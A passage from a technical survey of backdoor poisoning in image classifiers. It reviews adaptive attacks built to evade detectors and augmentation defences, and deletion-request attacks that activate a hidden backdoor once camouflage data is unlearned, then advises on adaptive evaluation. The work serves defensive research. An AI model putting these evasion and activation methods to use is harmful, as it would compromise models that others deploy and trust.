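| Clean-label | 98.7 | 98.8 | 4.8 |
| Clean-label, enhanced | 96.4 | 97.3 | 98.7 |

Flipping never worked against the clean-label attack because its trigger is symmetrical. The enhanced attacks defeated both alterations, but under conditions that favoured the attacker, who had prepared for exactly the alterations the defender used. In the BadNets tests, a quarter of the training data was also poisoned. In a second experiment, less tailored to the attacker, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) printed some triggered images and photographed them from different distances, as described in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*. The model still assigned every photograph with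 the enhanced patch to the target class, while the ordinary patch failed.

The result also matters for augmentation during training. When Li and colleagues tested the enhanced attacks, they also altered the clean training images, to rule out that the black padding had become a trigger itself. The backdoor survived even though the whole training set was augmented, because augmentation left the poisoned labels unchanged. Flipping a patched frog labelled "aeroplane" gives another patched frog labelled "aeroplane", with the patch in a new place. A defender who flips and shrinks a dataset that still contains the poison may therefore be making the trigger more robust.

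Later defences have mostly moved away from such simple alterations, and nobody seems to have tested them on the enhanced triggers. Stamping should still work in principle, since a defender who has the patch can also place it in many positions. Detectors that rely on sensitivity to transformations, such as D-BR and D-ST, are probably more vulnerable, because the enhanced attack reduces that sensitivity.

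### Poisoning adapted to mixup and CutMix

Attackers find it harder to prepare for augmentations that blend or cut images than for those that flip them. Borgnia and colleagues, who had found CutMix effective against patches, also tested Witches' Brew, an attack that targets a single test image. In their test, the attacker knew which augmentation the victim would use and prepared the poison on a network trained with it. The second-to-last column gives the higher of the two success rates. All figures are percentages.

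| Training | Basic attack | Adaptive attack | Better attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90 | 90 | 90 | 92.08 |
| Mixup | 45 | 72 | 72 | 91.50 |
| CutMix | 75 | 60 | 75 | 91.62 |
| Cutout | 60 | 81.25 | 81.25 | 91.64 |
| Mixup of four images | 5 | 55 | 55 | 87.45 |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5 | 20 | 20 | 86.05 |

Borgnia and colleagues conclude that CutMix does better than mixup against an adaptive attacker, probably because the attacker can't know where the pasted box will fall. But the adaptive attack on CutMix was weaker than the basic one, and an attacker who knows the defence is free to use the basic one. On that reading CutMix lets through 75% of attacks and mixup 72%, which is no difference at all with about 20 runs each, since the standard error is around ten points. (Neither 72% nor 81.25% can be a share of exactly 20 runs, so the number of runs must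 have varied.)

Both augmentations still did slightly better than flips and crops. Only MaxUp, which trains on whichever of several altered copies has the highest loss, kept most of its protection, but clean accuracy fell by six points.

This is useful evidence that augmentation still offers some protection when the attacker knows about it, but it doesn't cover backdoors, because Witches' Brew has no trigger that an attacker can reuse on other images. The networks were also trained from scratch, with no unlearning afterwards. No one has tested whether an attacker could design a reusable trigger that survives CutMix, or whether unlearning would then remove it.

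### Poisoned samples that resemble clean ones

Attackers can also target the step before unlearning, when the defender picks the forget set. Many detectors assume that poisoned samples form a separate cluster in the network's features. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduces two attacks designed to break that assumption, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch. Both leave the true labels on some of the triggered training images and use a weaker, more varied trigger in training than at test time.

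The attacker's correctly labelled images are the same kind a defender makes by stamping the trigger on images, but the attacker uses them to hide the backdoor rather than remove it. They weaken the link between trigger and target label enough that the poisoned samples no longer stand out. At test time the attacker uses the full-strength trigger, which makes up for the weaker link, though not always completely. Adaptive-Blend had an ASR of 76.5%, compared with 89.0% for ordinary Blend. Adaptive-Patch reached 97.5%.

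SPECTRE was the strongest of four cluster-based detectors tested on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled images. It found at least 96% of the poison from each of six ordinary attacks, but only 6.9% from Adaptive-Blend and none from Adaptive-Patch. After retraining without the flagged samples, the attack success rate was still 69.0% for Adaptive-Blend and 94.8% for Adaptive-Patch.

STRIP, a detector based on augmentation, also did badly. It blends a suspect image with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it tends to when a strong trigger is present. STRIP removed all the BadNets samples but only 21.3% of those from Adaptive-Patch. For the overlay trigger, the share removed fell from 17.3% to 0.7%. However, the attacks became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues raised the number of mislabelled images to 1,000.

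Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) isolated no poisoned samples from either adaptive attack. However, even for plain BadNets, only 4.2% of the samples it isolated (about 21 of 500) were poisoned. The dataset contained 150 poisoned samples, so a perfect detector would have reached only 30%. Most of ABL's poor performance therefore seems to come from the small amount of poison rather than the attacks' adaptive design.

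*Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay* (2024) argues against fixing the size of the forget set, since the defender doesn't know the poisoning rate. Its method instead flags samples above a confidence threshold, so the set can grow or shrink with the amount of poison. In its tests, unlearning worked best when the forget set covered at least 90% of the poison, whereas ABL had earlier needed only a tenth of it against BadNets.

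Augmentation complicates detection further. Qi and colleagues noticed that flips and crops during training could significantly change a detector's results. They ran the affected detectors on networks trained with and without augmentation and reported whichever result was better for the defence, though a real defender wouldn't know which to choose.

### What a wrong forget set does

In *LFPD*, Guo, Demontis and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning as well as detection. They applied gradient ascent to the samples flagged by each detector while training the network normally on the rest. Ascent on each flagged sample stopped once the network no longer gave the recorded label, which kept the loss from growing endlessly as it does in plain ascent. For Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 93.7% and ASR was 84.4% before unlearning.

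| Detector | Poison flagged | Clean images flagged | Clean accuracy after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beatrix | 0 | 0 | 93.7 | 80.3 |
| PIPD | 100 | 99.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| FCT | 85.3 | 80.6 | 22.5 | 1.6 |
| ConfusLearn | 78.6 | 58.9 | 47.1 | 31.3 |
| LFPD | 100 | 0 | 92.7 | 4.8 |

PIPD and FCT ruined the network, although they had the lowest ASRs in the table. PIPD, a refinement of ABL, flagged almost every image as poisoned. Gradient ascent then trained the network away from the right answers, and its accuracy fell far below the 10% expected from random guessing. FCT looks for poisoned images by comparing each image's features before and after transformations, so augmentation failed to identify the poison here too.

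Guo and colleagues set the thresholds in a way that exaggerates the collapse. For each detector, they chose the threshold that gave the largest gap between the shares of poisoned and clean images flagged. This requires knowing which samples are poisoned, and it can flag nearly everything when a detector has no useful signal. A strict limit on the size of the forget set would have protected accuracy but would probably have left the backdoor in place.

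Their own method, LFPD, looks for small details, such as corners, that unrelated images share. It left an ASR of 4.8% for Adaptive-Blend and 6.3% for Adaptive-Patch, with clean accuracy above 91%. But they measured ASR with the weak training trigger, whereas the attacks rely on a stronger one at test time. They also built LFPD for these particular attacks and didn't test it against an attacker who had adapted to it.

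Methods that don't take their forget set from the training data lose less effectiveness against adaptive attacks. Neural Cleanse, which stamps a reconstructed trigger on clean images, left an ASR of 2.2% for Adaptive-Patch and 1.7% for ordinary BadNets. It failed against Adaptive-Blend, leaving an ASR of 72.4%, but it also failed against ordinary Blend. *Isolate Trigger* (2025), a defence aimed at adaptive attacks, uses the same kind of repair. It gives a remaining ASR below 6.70%, but cites earlier work for that figure, which matches the highest result in the original Neural Cleanse experiments, so the figure is weak evidence about adaptive triggers.

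### Deletion requests that activate a backdoor

Some attacks use unlearning to activate a backdoor. Suppose a company trains a network on its users' data, checks it for backdoors, releases it, and then unlearns users' data on request, as privacy law may require. An attacker who is one of those users can submit poisoned samples together with camouflage samples that suppress the backdoor, so the network passes the check. The backdoor becomes active once the company unlearns the camouflage samples at the attacker's request.

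Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos (2025), in *ReVeil*, tested this with four triggers. The average ASRs, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Poison only | With camouflage | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.06 | 17.89 | 99.31 |
| Traffic signs | 97.56 | 6.62 | 96.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.65 | 9.24 | 93.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 95.96 | 11.57 | 95.23 |

Clean accuracy changed by little more than a point on average. With enough camouflage, the network also passed three standard backdoor tests, including Neural Cleanse.

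The camouflage consists of triggered images with their true labels and a little noise, so it works much like stamping. The attacker supplies the augmentation that protects the network and then withdraws it. Better unlearning wouldn't prevent this. Alam and colleagues used exact unlearning, which retrains the affected parts of the model without the deleted data. This produces a backdoored network, as training on only the remaining data would have.

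They expected approximate unlearning to have the same effect but didn't test it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, did, under stricter conditions. Every sample kept its true label, and the attacker could delete only samples that the attacker had submitted. On CIFAR-10, deleting 250 images, or 0.5% of the training set, had these effects:

| Unlearning method | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
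|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA (partial retraining) | 8.91 | 89.01 | 91.39 | 90.82 |
| PUMA (reweights remaining data) | 13.74 | 86.99 | 93.38 | 80.77 |
| First-order (gradient ascent) | 12.67 | 87.87 | 93.35 | 83.24 |

A loss of ten points or more should alert the company that something is wrong. But it wouldn't indicate an attack, because Zhao and colleagues report comparable losses after deleting the same number of clean samples.

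Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025), in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, designed an attack that could be hard to detect by inspecting deletion requests, because the request contains only unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, ASR rose from 28.3% to between 78.2% and 92.7%, depending on which of five unlearning methods the company used. However, the network was only about 71% accurate, and the attack was much less effective in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, where gradient ascent raised ASR only to about 40%. I-BAU was the most effective of the three defences that Arazzi and colleagues tried, but it still left an ASR of 59.4%.

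*Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker first uses a working backdoor and then has unlearning remove the traces, so anyone who examined the network afterwards might find nothing.

All of these attacks depend on an outsider choosing what the network forgets, and when. A deletion service lets outsiders make both choices, often after its safety checks are over. A defender repairing a suspect network chooses the forget set, can refuse to unlearn samples that look harmless, and can test the result before anyone uses it. This defender is much harder to exploit, but a detector that groups images by a shared trigger could still flag the correctly labelled ones too. Gradient ascent on those images would train the network not to classify a frog with the trigger patch as a frog, which would undo the protection they provide.

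A service can reduce the risk by repeating its backdoor checks after deletions. Alam and colleagues ran their three tests while the camouflage was still in place. Once the camouflage is deleted, the backdoor is as strong as an ordinary one, so the same tests should be more likely to find it. Removing it may still be difficult. When Zhao and colleagues applied fine-pruning to their activated networks, ASR dropped clearly only after pruning had also seriously damaged clean accuracy.

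### What tests on known triggers can support

Suppose a combined method reduces the ASR of BadNets, Blend and WaNet to 1% and loses one point of clean accuracy. This result shows only that the method removes those triggers, at the tested poisoning rates, on networks like the ones tested. It may not remove backdoors in general, because alternative triggers may still work and attackers who know the method may adapt to it. *InstantForget* recommends evaluating detection, correction, accuracy on the target class and robustness to adaptive attacks separately, because success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

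An adaptive evaluation should first fix the defence, including its thresholds, learning rates and stopping rule. The attacker then learns the method and its settings, but not the random seeds or the defender's clean images. Letting the defender retune after seeing each attack would give it information that a real defender lacks.

Evaluators should let the attacker prepare for the augmentation, the selection of the forget set, and both together. The CutMix results show why evaluators should judge each defence by the highest ASR from any of the attacks, including the basic ones. They should also use the attacker's full-strength trigger at test time and try small amounts of poison as well as the usual 10%.

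If the combined method fails, evaluators can find out which part failed by repeating the unlearning with a forget set that contains all the poisoned samples and nothing else. The detector was at fault if ASR then falls to near zero, and the unlearning or the augmentation was if it stays high. Reporting the share of poison and of clean images in the forget set would make the cause clearer, as would reporting clean accuracy and triggered accuracy alongside every ASR.

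The evaluation should also include attacks made after the repair. Zhu and colleagues' BI-BAU paper considers an attacker who can only send inputs to the repaired network and observe its outputs, which is realistic for a public service. If users can request deletions, the evaluation should include malicious requests and measure the attack success rate again after the network has processed them.

Comparing unlearning with and without augmentation requires a separate attack tuned to each version. An attack tuned only against the combination could make it look weaker than unlearning alone. If the attack is tuned only against unlearning, augmentation could look like a solution just because the attacker hadn't prepared for it.
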